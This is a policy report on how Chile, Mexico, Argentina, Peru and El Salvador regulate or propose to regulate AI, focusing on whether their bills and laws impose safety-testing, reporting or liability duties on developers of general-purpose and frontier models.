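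According to Amunátegui and colleagues, Amazon told the Chamber in 2024 that the bill's categories of unacceptable and high risk were too broad, and that the bill could contradict or duplicate existing law. Chile's Consejo para la Transparencia, the public body that oversees access to government information, also warned of overlaps. Other critics objected that the bill's definition of an AI system put very different technologies under the same rules, and that its principles had no clear content.

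Amazon had a point about high risk. The bill defines a "significant risk" by the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration and its capacity to affect one or more people, but does not set a threshold for how much risk is significant. However, limiting the high-risk category to a fixed list of uses, as a company might prefer, would also remove the ministry's only way to reach a general-purpose system.

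The bill's message explained most of these choices. According to the message, the bill set broad, simple standards because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably, and left the details to regulations, with a role for industry and users. It used the OECD's definition of an AI system so that the law could adapt as uses changed. To limit the burden on companies, it included regulatory sandboxes and allowed lighter standards for small firms.

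They could also point to long consultations. Etcheverry (2024), the science minister who sponsored the bill, said that deputies had heard about 100 experts over eight months and that the Senate's working group had involved more than 100 specialists. By June 2025 the science ministry was holding separate discussions with parliamentary advisers, Senate experts and industry, according to CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025).

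These replies respond reasonably well to the criticism that the bill was rigid. They don't address the objection about foundation models, because the bill still relies on a list of uses, even if that list is more flexible.

The choice of regulator has a similar weakness. The bill gives supervision to the data protection agency because, according to the message, every AI system runs on data. The agency could demand any information it needed from an operator, which might include a developer's safety tests, but the bill doesn't require developers to run any. Handling privacy complaints also doesn't prepare the agency well to judge whether a model can break into a power company's network.

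### The Kast government's plan

In August 2026, Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and objected that it followed European legislation centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported. The government planned to replace the text completely within days. It looked to the United States and Singapore, which it saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

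Experts warned in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) that it would be hard to reduce bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Lincolao answered this kind of criticism in October by calling the choice between innovation and safety false. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) described her planned text as more flexible and free of risk categories. She wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and argued that a country that only observes is a "pasajero" (passenger).

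California regulates frontier models without sorting AI uses into risk categories, and Chile's government could have done the same. A rule like California's would also have exempted Chilean start-ups, because its compute threshold is high. If Lincolao is right that innovation and safety are compatible, such a rule is one of the less burdensome ways to achieve both.

The amendment did not arrive within days, partly because of doubts elsewhere in the government. *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), published by Cooperativa on 4 November, reports that the finance ministry, the president's close advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft. One dispute was over 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms, which would let a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profits at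 once instead of over several years. The owner of a new data centre would pay much less tax at the start, and the treasury would lose revenue in those years.

None of the reported objections concerned powerful models. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, the columnist Renzo Gandolfi (2026) wanted Chile to ask which form of governance would protect people while the country developed its own AI capabilities. He argued that the debate should not become a quarrel between politicians, or between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it.

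The Senate committee unanimously approved the bill in general before the government filed its amendment. In Chile, such a vote accepts the idea of legislating and leaves the individual articles for later votes, so senators could vote for it while disagreeing about the risk tiers. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the stated aim was a rule proportional to each technology's context and actual impact. Amendments were provisionally due by 4 December.

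A dispute over AI and copyright moved ahead separately, in the government's broad economic reform bill. In July 2026 the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of the article on the subject, although members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged in that bill, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026).

In July 2026, the Chamber approved in general, with 128 votes, a separate bill on deepfakes that would place requirements on platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The bill would also create a right to "digital integrity" protecting a person's image, body and voice even after death, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026).

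### The amendment of 4 December 2026

The government filed its substitute amendment on the day of the deadline. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) summarises it as an enabling framework law that would let people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The law would focus strongly on the state and leave penalties to sectoral and general laws. Minister Lincolao told the newspaper that the amendment enshrines "la libertad para innovar" (the freedom to innovate).

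The 2024 bill did not require companies to get approval for high-risk systems either, so the promise of no prior authorisation is a smaller change than leaving penalties to other laws. Under the 2024 bill, companies had to follow the rules and withdraw a system that broke them. The bill also had its own list of infractions and put one agency in charge of all of them.

This approach could work for the clinic in the earlier example, which already answers to the health authorities. It is less suited to the company that developed the clinic's model, because that company belongs to no regulated sector in Chile. General laws would still apply to it, including those on consumer protection and personal data. Chile also passed a law on computer crime in 2022 and one on cybersecurity in 2024, so someone who attacked a hospital with a model's help would be committing a crime. But punishing the attacker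 does not make the developer check beforehand whether its model could help with such an attack.

Olmos and Rivera's summary mentions no definition of general-purpose models, no compute threshold and no duty to test or report. A law presented in these terms is unlikely to contain strict rules for frontier developers, though a short transparency duty would be consistent with its aims. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works would be left for the debate in Congress, which suggests the finance ministry's objections had some effect.

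Senators can still amend the government's text, but the Constitution limits what they can add on their own. Only the president may propose tax changes or give new powers to a public body. Senators could therefore define frontier models or add a duty to publish safety tests, but they would need Kast's support to give an agency the power to inspect those models. Their changes must also relate directly to the bill's central ideas. This should not be an obstacle, because the original bill was meant both to promote AI and to protect people from its harmful effects.

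If the Senate changes the Chamber's text, the bill returns to the deputies, who can accept the changes by a simple majority. If they reject them, a committee from both houses must look for a compromise, and the risk tiers that the deputies approved in 2025 could come back into the negotiation.

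## What have Mexico and Argentina proposed?

As of early December 2026, neither Mexico nor Argentina has a general AI law or specific rules for general-purpose models. Mexico's Congress wants to pass a general law by the end of the year, but a constitutional amendment that would give it clear power to do so still appears to be pending. A Senate draft from April 2026 would ban certain practices and create a national AI authority. In Argentina, nearly fifty bills had made no significant progress by late 2025. President Javier Milei wants to attract AI companies with tax benefits and a promise not to impose preventive controls.

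### Does Mexico's Congress have the power to pass a general AI law?

Mexico's states keep every power that the Constitution does not expressly give to the federal authorities. Article 73 lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and AI isn't one of them. Congress can still regulate AI within fields it already controls, such as banking. It is less clear whether Congress can pass a "general law" on AI. In Mexico, a general law divides responsibility for a subject between the federal government, the states and the municipalities, and binds all three. A general AI law could, for example, tell state police forces when they may use facial recognition. If the law had no clear basis in the Constitution, a state could challenge it in the Supreme Court.

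Mexico's states have meanwhile begun passing AI laws without waiting for Congress. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) reported in August that state legislators had introduced about 200 AI initiatives and passed 39, but that only two states define AI. Some of these laws may not last. Monsivais Preciado's *Aprueba comisión dictamen que deroga 'la Ley Serrano'* (2026) reports that a committee of the San Luis Potosí state congress voted in July to repeal a weeks-old criminal reform on the use of AI.

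Federal bills have dealt with the constitutional question in different ways. *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Madero Muñoz, 2023) relies on an existing power in Article 73 that covers commerce, among other subjects. *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) proposes a general law, but its opening cites only a senator's right to introduce bills. *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026) cites Article 135, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, although its title describes only an ordinary law.

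Others want to amend Article 73 first. Sanmiguel Sánchez, a senator from the opposition party PAN, proposed adding AI to paragraph XVII. In August 2026, Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the governing party Morena in the Chamber of Deputies, proposed changing the same paragraph. Congress would then consult the state legislatures on a general law, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026).

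Jiménez's amendment would let Congress pass laws on "el uso e implementación de los sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial" (the use and implementation of AI systems), as quoted in Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). The phrase doesn't mention models or their development. If Congress later required developers to test a model before release, a company could argue that the new power applies only after someone puts a system to use. Adding the word "development" to the amendment would rule out that argument.

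Congress may not need the amendment to regulate frontier developers. Paragraph XVII already lets it legislate on information and communication technologies, including the internet, and it can also regulate commerce nationwide. A short federal law requiring companies to publish a safety framework and report incidents would assign no duties to the states, so it would not have to be a general law. The courts have not ruled on such a law, but its constitutionality is much less doubtful than that of rules on state schools or police.

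### Where the amendment stands

In July 2026 Mexico's Senate was preparing a committee report on AI regulation while a constitutional amendment advanced in parallel, according to Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026). The amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and the approval of most state legislatures. It had not passed by 14 September, when La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that a party group in the Chamber would support regulation "una vez aprobada la reforma constitucional" (once the constitutional reform is approved). There appears to have been no report of its passage by early December.

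Congress can move faster when it wants to. Another 2026 amendment would allow it to pass a general law on femicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The Senate received it on 31 March, and Lovera reported that committees had already approved it and the full Senate was about to vote. Its only purpose was to give Congress the power to legislate, which the AI amendment would also do.

Work on the AI law has continued without the amendment. In September, *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) described Congress as moving towards a general law by the end of 2026. On 24 November, the Academia Mexicana de la Comunicación announced that it had made 58 proposals on an AI bill in the Senate (Quadratín Edomex, *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA*, 2026). A law before the end of December would therefore need either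 a very quick amendment or a decision to rely on existing powers.

### The main Mexican bills

Legislators have introduced several competing proposals. Jiménez also proposed a federal AI law more than a year before proposing the amendment (gazette of Mexico's Cámara de Diputados, 2025).

| Date | Proposal | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Law Regulating the Use of AI | Senator Gustavo Madero, Plural Group |
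| 30 April 2025 | Federal Law for the Ethical, Sovereign and Inclusive Development of AI | Gabriela Jiménez and other Morena deputies |
| 3 December 2025 | General Law for the Use and Control of AI in the Public and Private Sectors | Senator Juanita Guerra, Green Party (PVEM) |
| 11 February 2026 | National AI Law | Senator Karina Ruiz, Morena |
| April 2026 | Senate draft law on the use of AI | Senate, after ten months of consultation |

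None of these has become law. The Senate draft is the most relevant to what Congress might pass this year, and probably came from the Senate's AI commission. Vocero reported that its chair, Rolando Zapata Bello of the opposition party PRI, said the commission was building an "essential, elementary and basic" framework.

El Cronista's account of the draft is fairly full but deserves some caution. The newspaper calls the proposal the first of its kind in Mexico, despite the earlier bills. It also lists the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones among the bodies the law would create, although that agency already exists.

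The draft sorts infractions into minor, serious and very serious. Penalties range from a public reprimand to fines, suspension and the permanent closure of a platform or service. The very serious infractions include:

- using AI for cognitive, political or electoral manipulation that goes against democratic principles;
- operating autonomous systems capable of causing serious harm to people;
- developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation.

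The ban on fraud tools applies to developers, but it covers only tools designed mainly for fraud. That would include a program that criminals sell to one another, but almost certainly not a general-purpose model. A model that writes convincing messages from a fake bank also writes letters for real banks, so its developer can truthfully deny that it was designed mainly for fraud.

The ban on autonomous systems is much broader. As El Cronista describes it, the ban applies even if no harm occurs and humans supervise the system, so it could cover a surgical robot or a self-driving lorry as well as an AI agent that can break into a power company's network. If the legal text is equally broad, regulators will have to decide which dangerous systems to tolerate. The ban applies to operating a system, so a company that only trains the underlying model might not violate it.

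Another provision could affect general-purpose developers more directly. The draft bans practices that cause serious harm to women or girls, either intentionally or "como resultado previsible de su diseño" (as a foreseeable result of their design). A company that releases an image generator without safeguards may not intend people to make fake nudes with it, but can easily foresee that they will. Unlike the fraud rule, this one gives developers a reason to test their models for likely misuse before release. The provision covers only one kind of victim and harm, but legislators could apply the same standard of foreseeability to weapons or cyberattacks.

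El Cronista mentions no definition of general-purpose models, no compute threshold and no duty to evaluate a model before release. The proposed Autoridad Nacional en Inteligencia Artificial would issue certifications, impose penalties and publish annual reports on emerging risks. Those reports could cover the dangerous abilities of new models if developers had to give the authority their test results.

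The draft would also introduce "neurorights", which protect mental privacy, personal identity and freedom of thought from AI and neurotechnology. It combines these restrictions with tax incentives, credit and guarantee funds for Mexican AI projects, and a national development fund. These incentives are mainly meant to help start-ups and small firms, which are unlikely to train frontier models.

### What kind of law do Mexican legislators want?

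At a September 2026 discussion at Mexico's national university, UNAM, Zapata Bello argued for a flexible general law based on principles. Navarrete Lezama reported that it would require the state to issue a national AI strategy and would distinguish risky systems from those subject to self-regulation. A general-purpose model could fall into either group, depending on whether the law classified it by its declared purpose.

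Deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez also wanted a general law, but a short one that would serve as a "plan de vuelo" (flight plan) and leave the detail to reforms in health, education, finance and intellectual property. Model developers belong to none of these sectors, so the short law itself would need a rule for them, as with the sectoral plans in Brazil and Chile.

Speakers at the event were more concerned with Mexico's role as a producer of AI. Salma Jalife, head of the think tank Centro México Digital, warned of a lack of investment and infrastructure, and questioned writing rules before understanding the "systems, models and algorithms" they would govern. Her colleague Alberto Farca wanted better use of public data. Jalife's objection is reasonable for detailed technical standards, but a duty to disclose test results would help legislators gain the understanding she thinks they lack.

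López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, warned in November that a rushed law could do as much damage as having no rules. López-Portillo favoured an independent body with resources, clear powers and academic support to coordinate and supervise AI. Such expertise matters especially for frontier models, because an authority without it would have to rely on the developer's claims about what a model can do.

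### The Mexican government's position

President Claudia Sheinbaum supports regulating AI but appears not to have proposed a general AI law of her own. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that observers expected the executive to draft a proposal with the digital agency's help, possibly in the second half of that year. In July 2026, Sheinbaum was still announcing a debate on the country's technological future and AI regulation, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*.

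Deputies from Morena, Mexico's ruling party, said they were ready to legislate on AI, and one of them, Claudia Rivera Vivanco, asked colleagues to start work on a bill she had introduced a few weeks earlier. The bill is meant to protect privacy and human rights without slowing progress, and would require transparency and safeguards against corruption. She linked it to President Sheinbaum's plan for public forums on AI, digital platforms and children's mental health. These concerns would probably lead to rules for chatbots and social networks before any rules on what the underlying models can do.

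The president did include AI in one constitutional proposal. Gobierno de México's *Reforma Electoral* (2026), presented on 25 February, lists AI among ten subjects, alongside campaign spending and broadcasting time. Integralia (2026), a political consultancy, calls the reform the executive's only setback in that legislative period. The main disputes were probably about other parts of the reform, such as proportional representation and the number of legislators.

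By October, job losses and privacy were the main concerns in the Senate's debate, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026). Legislators and specialists also raised security and human rights, and wanted rules suited to Mexico's circumstances.

### Argentina's bills in Congress

Argentina's Congress has considered almost every type of AI bill without passing a general law. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues found that none of the nearly fifty bills before Congress in September 2025 had made significant progress. Many have probably lapsed since, because a bill generally expires if neither house passes it by the end of the parliamentary year after its introduction.

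Several of the bills propose a general framework with principles, technical definitions, risk categories, impact assessments and measures to reduce risk. None of the Argentine bills in Silva and Garcia's survey defines systemic risk. A general framework of this kind would probably treat a general-purpose model according to its declared use, as Chile's 2024 bill does.

Some Argentine bills would create regulatory sandboxes for AI business models to attract investment. Argentina has no AI-specific rules for a sandbox to relax, so the sandboxes would mainly help companies in sectors that are already regulated, such as banking or health, rather than frontier developers.

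Other bills would create institutes, councils or observatories, add deepfake offences to the Criminal Code, guide the use of AI in schools, or amend consumer law. A smaller group would require labels on AI-generated content. These would probably affect general-purpose developers more directly than the other bills, because it is often easiest to add a label in the software that generates the image or text. But labelling addresses deception, and would not stop a chatbot from explaining how to attack a water system.

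### Milei's plan to attract AI companies

Milei's government has promoted AI far more than it has restricted it. At an official AI event in December 2024, Milei cited Argentina's energy, land, climate and skilled workers as reasons to invest. The government created an AI unit in the security ministry in July 2024 and launched a programme for AI in education in May 2025.

The plan became more specific in June 2026, when Milei published a column in the *Financial Times*. It called for a special legal regime to encourage AI while keeping the technology "sin regular" (unregulated), according to La Capital's *Milei promueve el desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial en Argentina* (2026). Diario Panorama's *Milei defendió una IA sin regulaciones y propuso crear empresas* reports that the column also supported a new legal framework for AI agents and companies operated by AI. iProfesional's *Milei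 llevó al Financial Times su plan para desarrollar la IA* (2026) says the aim is to attract large technology investments.

Brasil de Fato's *Como Milei quer transformar a Argentina em um laboratório desregulado de IA* (2026) quotes Milei's comparison that he wants Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of navigation. Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) reports that in September he argued that "la prudencia no significa miedo" (prudence does not mean fear), rejected preventive controls, and announced tax benefits and a dedicated legal framework for AI companies.

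Leaving AI "unregulated" in this sense requires new legislation, because ordinary company law expects human directors and a president cannot normally grant tax benefits alone. *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026) reports that by late September Milei was promoting a bill that would, among other things, give AI "legal personality", which technology analysts called a "salto al vacío" (leap into the void). There is no sign that Congress had passed it by early December.

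Press descriptions of the plan differ on whether AI would manage companies or become a legal person itself. La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) describes semi-autonomous companies managed by AI. A company is already a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, so letting software manage it would not make the software a legal person. Giving the AI itself legal personality would go much further, because the AI could then hold assets and owe debts in its own name.

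In both cases, the difficult question is who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent built on a foreign frontier model runs a small Argentine trading company and cheats hundreds of customers. The customers could sue the company, but it might have almost no money, so they would then want to sue the people who set it up or the model's developer. If the law shielded both, the customers would bear most of the loss. If the law held the developer responsible, the developer would have a strong reason to test how its agents behave without supervision.

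### What light regulation would mean for frontier developers and data centres

Argentina's policy would not require a developer like OpenAI or Google to get a local licence, run safety tests or publish a risk framework. But a company that sells its model in Europe must comply with the EU's AI Act even if it trained the model in Argentina, and large American developers still have duties under California's law. Argentina's policy would make the most difference to companies that stay out of those markets, and to businesses that want to try forms of automation that other countries might not allow.

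Data centres depend on different rules, especially those on tax, electricity, imports and land. In 2024, Argentina's Congress passed the RIGI, an incentive regime for large investments that offers qualifying projects, including those in technology, lower taxes and 30 years of legal stability. In October 2025, OpenAI and Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for an Argentine data centre project worth up to $25 billion, but such a letter does not oblige anyone to build.

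Argentina could welcome these projects and still regulate frontier models. Companies choosing a data centre site care a great deal about cheap power and stable taxes, and publishing a safety framework they have already written for California would cost them very little in comparison. Milei could also require companies to report serious incidents without abandoning his stated policy, because reporting an incident after it happens isn't a preventive control.

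### How far existing law goes

Mexico and Argentina both have rules that apply to any technology, including general-purpose models, although legislators wrote them to address other problems.

| Area | Mexico | Argentina | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Federal law on data held by private parties, replaced in 2025 | Law 25.326 of 2000 | Protects people's data but does not address a model's dangerous abilities |
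| Consumers | Federal consumer protection law | Law 24.240 | Covers misleading or faulty services, mostly after harm occurs |
| Copyright | Federal copyright law | Law 11.723 of 1933 | Protects authors but says nothing about safety |
| Crime | Federal and state criminal codes | Criminal Code, with computer crimes added in 2008 | Punishes the offender without requiring developers to prevent misuse |

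Data protection law applies when a developer trains on personal information or stores users' conversations. Argentina's law doesn't require consent for data from public sources with unrestricted access, an exception that a developer could invoke for much of the web. In Mexico, a government ministry now supervises private companies' use of data, because Congress abolished the independent authority that used to do so. In March 2026, deputy Oscar Bautista Villegas proposed adding a chapter on digital identity to Mexico's data protection law, according to the gazette of the Cámara de Diputados (2026).

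Copyright law gives authors grounds to object when a developer copies their work for training, but neither Mexico's nor Argentina's statute was written with AI training in mind. Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a work created entirely by AI cannot be copyrighted because an author must be human. That ruling affects who owns a model's output but doesn't settle whether a developer can lawfully train on other people's books.

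In either country, the clinic that uses a foreign company's model to decide which patients to see first must protect the patients' data and answer for negligent care. Argentina's consumer law may help an injured patient more, because it makes producers, distributors and sellers jointly liable for harm from a defective or risky product or service, without proof of fault. The patient could argue that the model's developer is a producer. The developer would reply that it supplied a general tool and that the clinic chose how to use it.

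Like Chile, both countries could prosecute people who used the model to hack the clinic, but no law in the table clearly requires the developer to test whether the model can help with hacking or to report the attack.

### Is Mexico unable to legislate and Argentina unwilling?

Doubt about whether Mexico's Congress has the constitutional power to pass a general AI law is real, but it explains less about why the country has no such law than it seems to. Vocero reported that Zapata Bello spoke of analysing the "trazo constitucional" (constitutional design) before moving to a general law. However, members of Morena and the PAN have both proposed amending the same paragraph of the constitution to give Congress this power, and a Green Party senator from the governing coalition has proposed a general law. They may disagree about what the law should contain, but there is little sign of opposition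 to giving Congress the power. It is therefore too simple to say that Mexico lacks an AI law because its politicians lack agreement and constitutional power, while Argentina lacks one by choice.

The governing coalition also has the votes to amend the Constitution when its members agree. Integralia reports that this supermajority quickly passed priority reforms on working hours, security, water, infrastructure and health. AI was not among these priorities. Congress approved only 55 (roughly 3%) of the approximately 1,900 bills that legislators introduced from February to April 2026, so a bill without the government's backing is likely to wait, whatever its constitutional basis. Low priority explains the delay until mid-2026 better than a lack of constitutional authority does, though Sheinbaum's call for a debate in July may have made AI a higher priority.

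Argentina's lack of an AI law reflects a choice by President Milei more clearly than one by Congress. Milei has repeatedly rejected preventive controls and presents their absence as a reason to invest. His party held only a small minority of seats in both houses until December 2025, so the opposition had time to pass an AI bill and force him to decide whether to veto it, but none of the bills got far. The previous government had not passed an AI law either, and its 2023 recommendations on ethical AI were not binding.

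Mexico's leaders want a law that restricts harmful uses of AI. The Senate draft contains at least one test, foreseeable harm from a system's design, that could apply to a general-purpose developer. Argentina's President Milei instead wants a law that gives AI companies tax benefits and new legal forms. If both succeed, Argentina will have a special legal regime for AI companies, and its lack of safety duties for frontier developers will be much more clearly a choice than it is today.

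## What do the laws of Peru and El Salvador and the bills of other countries say?

Peru and El Salvador were the first countries in Latin America to have general AI laws in force. Peru's rules cover uses of AI and contain nothing specific to general-purpose models. El Salvador's rules mention these models mainly to exempt their providers from registration. Its law also protects registered developers from liability when other people misuse their tools. Colombia's Congress let a bill lapse in 2026 without debating it, and Costa Rica's main bill bases duties on uses and risks rather than on particular models.

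### Peru's law and its regulation

Peru's Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023 to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The law mostly sets out principles, and CELE explains that the detailed rules are in a later regulation from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (the prime minister's office), the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). The government published the regulation on 9 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

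The regulation sorts uses of AI into three tiers. It bans using AI to:

- manipulate people's decisions through deception or by exploiting their vulnerabilities;
- create lethal autonomous capabilities in civilian settings;
- carry out mass surveillance without a legal basis, or with disproportionate effects on rights;
- infer sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political views from biometric data, or score people in ways that lead to discrimination;
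- categorise people in public places through live biometric identification, except to verify identity or investigate serious crimes;
- predict from a person's profile that they will commit a crime.

The high-risk uses include managing critical assets such as power and water systems, assessing children at school, hiring and dismissing workers, scoring borrowers, and deciding who gets social benefits or health care. All other uses count as "acceptable risk".

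Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system must tell users beforehand what it is for, what it does and what kinds of decisions it can make. Companies must also keep a record of how the system works, its data sources, its logic and its expected social effects. For important decisions in areas such as health, justice and finance, trained staff must be able to stop, correct or overrule the system.

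Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact before they develop or deploy it, but for companies this is voluntary. A company that does an assessment must keep it for three years and may receive official recognition. Making assessments voluntary for companies weakens the regulation considerably. A company that suspects its system is dangerous has a legal reason to avoid an assessment, because a court could later demand the resulting documents.

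### Where a general-purpose model fits in Peru

Peru's regulation defines a developer as anyone who designs, programs or trains an AI-based system. Its definition of an AI-based system covers generative AI, because it includes systems that produce "content" as well as predictions and decisions. But the regulation doesn't define general-purpose or generative models, and it has no compute threshold or concept of systemic risk. It mentions models mainly in its provisions on promoting AI. For example, developers can test models in a regulatory sandbox, and the government offers recognition to those who release their models openly.

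The Peruvian government had the chance to include rules for models. When it held a public consultation on the draft in November and December 2024, the EU's AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models, had already entered into force.

A general chatbot would normally be an acceptable-risk system, but Article 31 requires developers and deployers of systems in every tier to have clear policies and procedures on security, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must also teach their staff about the risks of AI. A frontier developer's policies might resemble the safety framework that California requires, but Peru doesn't require the company to publish them, test its model or address any particular danger.

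Peru's regulation could cover a powerful model more easily than Chile's 2024 bill, which relies heavily on the provider's intended use. In Peru, whether a use is high-risk depends on its "posibles consecuencias no deseadas" (possible unintended consequences) as well as its stated objective. The list of high-risk uses ends with a general clause covering any use that endangers life, physical safety or fundamental rights, if the system is also very hard for humans to supervise or very likely to cause discrimination.

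Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of its computer network. Peru's regulator could argue that this is a high-risk use even if the developer sells the agent as an office assistant. But the regulator would have to point to a particular use, so it couldn't easily classify the underlying model as high-risk before anyone had used it that way.

The clinic in the earlier examples uses a foreign company's model to decide which patients to see first, which is a high-risk use in Peru. Another gap is that the regulation places the duties for this use on "the developer or implementer" without dividing them between the two. The clinic can tell patients how it uses the model, but it can't record data sources that it doesn't know. The developer knows them, but could argue that the clinic should keep the record because it chose this use. No article explicitly requires the developer to give the clinic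 the documents it needs.

### Peru's timetable and regulator

Peru is phasing in the transparency rules and companies' other duties by sector. The bans have applied since January 2026 because this timetable does not cover them.

| Companies' uses of AI | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | 10 September 2026 |
| Transport, commerce and labour | 10 September 2027 |
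| Production, agriculture, energy and mining | 10 September 2028 |
| Everything else | 10 September 2029 |

Small companies have until September 2027 to comply and microenterprises until September 2028, whatever their sector. Read literally, this gives a small maker of farming software a year less than a large one, which the government probably didn't intend. It's more worrying that private energy companies have until 2028 to meet the duties for managing the power grid, which is a high-risk use.

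Developers of general-purpose models may struggle to tell which deadline applies to them, because it depends on where people use the AI. Hospitals and banks already use such models, so the regulator could decide that the developers' duties began in September 2026. A developer could argue that a general assistant belongs in the last group, which has until 2029.

Peru's regulator is the Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (SGTD), a digital government office under the prime minister. It can request information, send technical alerts and issue binding opinions on what AI rules mean. It can also approve standards for AI development, so it could probably explain how the regulation applies to general-purpose models without a new law.

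The SGTD can't fine a company under this regulation. If it finds a breach, it informs other authorities, such as the data protection or consumer agencies, which must then act under their own laws. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues cite a 2024 warning from the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, that regulation without strong institutions could remain rhetorical. The group was referring to Peru's lack of an AI strategy. The government approved a strategy in April 2026, but the concern also applies to a regulator that can't impose penalties.

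A bill published by Peru's Congress would let authorities punish breaches of the country's AI law and its regulation under each sector's administrative rules. Like the sectoral plans in Brazil and Chile, it might not apply to model developers.

Peru's government has also asked Congress for powers to legislate its own reforms in cybersecurity, digital governance, open finance and financial inclusion, according to *Tablero digital 2026*, published in September by Montezuma (2026), head of the consultancy Niubox. Montezuma does not list general-purpose models among the subjects.

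### El Salvador's law to promote AI

El Salvador's Asamblea Legislativa passed the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025) on 26 February 2025 and amended it in July. The law came from President Nayib Bukele's government, and its main purpose is to encourage development and research.

The law defines generative models as AI models designed to create new content, such as text, images or audio, from patterns in their training data. It covers anyone who develops or uses such models, but no article sets duties specific to generative models.

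El Salvador's law created the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), whose director the president appoints for five years. ANIA both promotes AI and supervises compliance. Like Peru's SGTD, it is meant to report breaches to the company's regulator, if the company has one.

The law contains no tax breaks. It promises support for laboratories, access to renewable energy and help with registering inventions under international treaties. Its most valuable incentives for developers are legal protections, called safeguards, for those who join a national register:

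- Authorities should avoid court orders that limit the use of openly accessible data for AI, provided that the use respects copyright and privacy.
- Researchers are not liable for unwanted results of experiments, unless they deploy the system commercially or directly interfere with users' rights.
- Developers and operators are not liable when third parties misuse their tools, if they can show reasonable efforts to meet established standards of safety, ethics and operation.
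- Exporters are not liable for how people use the technology abroad, if they comply with export law and the relevant international agreements.

To keep these protections, companies must follow any technical rules that apply to them. If they use AI commercially or to decide on access to rights and services, they must also tell people when AI made or shaped a decision, explain the decision, and let them challenge it before a human.

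Article 26 separately forbids restrictions on using, modifying, developing or integrating open-source models and their weights, provided that people comply with Salvadoran law and international agreements. Hacking with an open model would still be a crime. But if tests showed that an open model was unusually good at hacking, the authorities would need another law to stop companies from using it. The EU's open-source exemption, by contrast, does not cover models with systemic risk.

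The law requires ANIA to create a framework for assessing AI risks, but compliance is mandatory only for systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data. A public chatbot would probably qualify because it stores users' conversations, but a model that designs pathogens from published scientific data might not. The criterion makes sense for protecting privacy but is a poor indicator of how much damage a model could do.

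### What ANIA's rules add

The agency supplied much of the missing detail in August 2025. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025) define a developer as anyone who develops an AI system "o un modelo de IA de propósito general" (or a general-purpose AI model) and markets it under their own name, even for free. They don't define a general-purpose model, but they define "AI model" and "AI system" separately, which Brazil's Senate text doesn't do.

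Organisations must register if they use AI as the main factor in important decisions about health, credit, employment, education or public services, or if they use live biometric identification in public places. Article 12 exempts companies that only offer models, APIs or cloud services. It also exempts systems still in training, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals.

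Developers still have some duties under Article 9. They must make reasonable efforts to design systems responsibly, document their known limitations, suitable uses and safety measures, and give operators guidance on safe use. A clinic in El Salvador could therefore expect more help from a developer than a clinic in Peru could. Brazil's Senate text requires comparable documentation only from developers of systems with systemic risk.

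Article 9 has two weaknesses. It applies to developers of "AI systems", so a company that supplies only a model might argue that it isn't covered, despite the definition of a developer. The duty also ends with the initial documentation, so the article doesn't require a company to warn its customers if it later discovers a serious flaw.

ANIA has also limited its own power to get information. It may request only broad information, such as performance figures and summaries of data, and only from organisations covered by the registration article. It can't demand source code, weights, raw training data or details of internal research, or order outside audits of them. These limits reassure companies that fear leaks, but ANIA would struggle to check a developer's claim that its model is safe. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can get access to a model and evaluate it.

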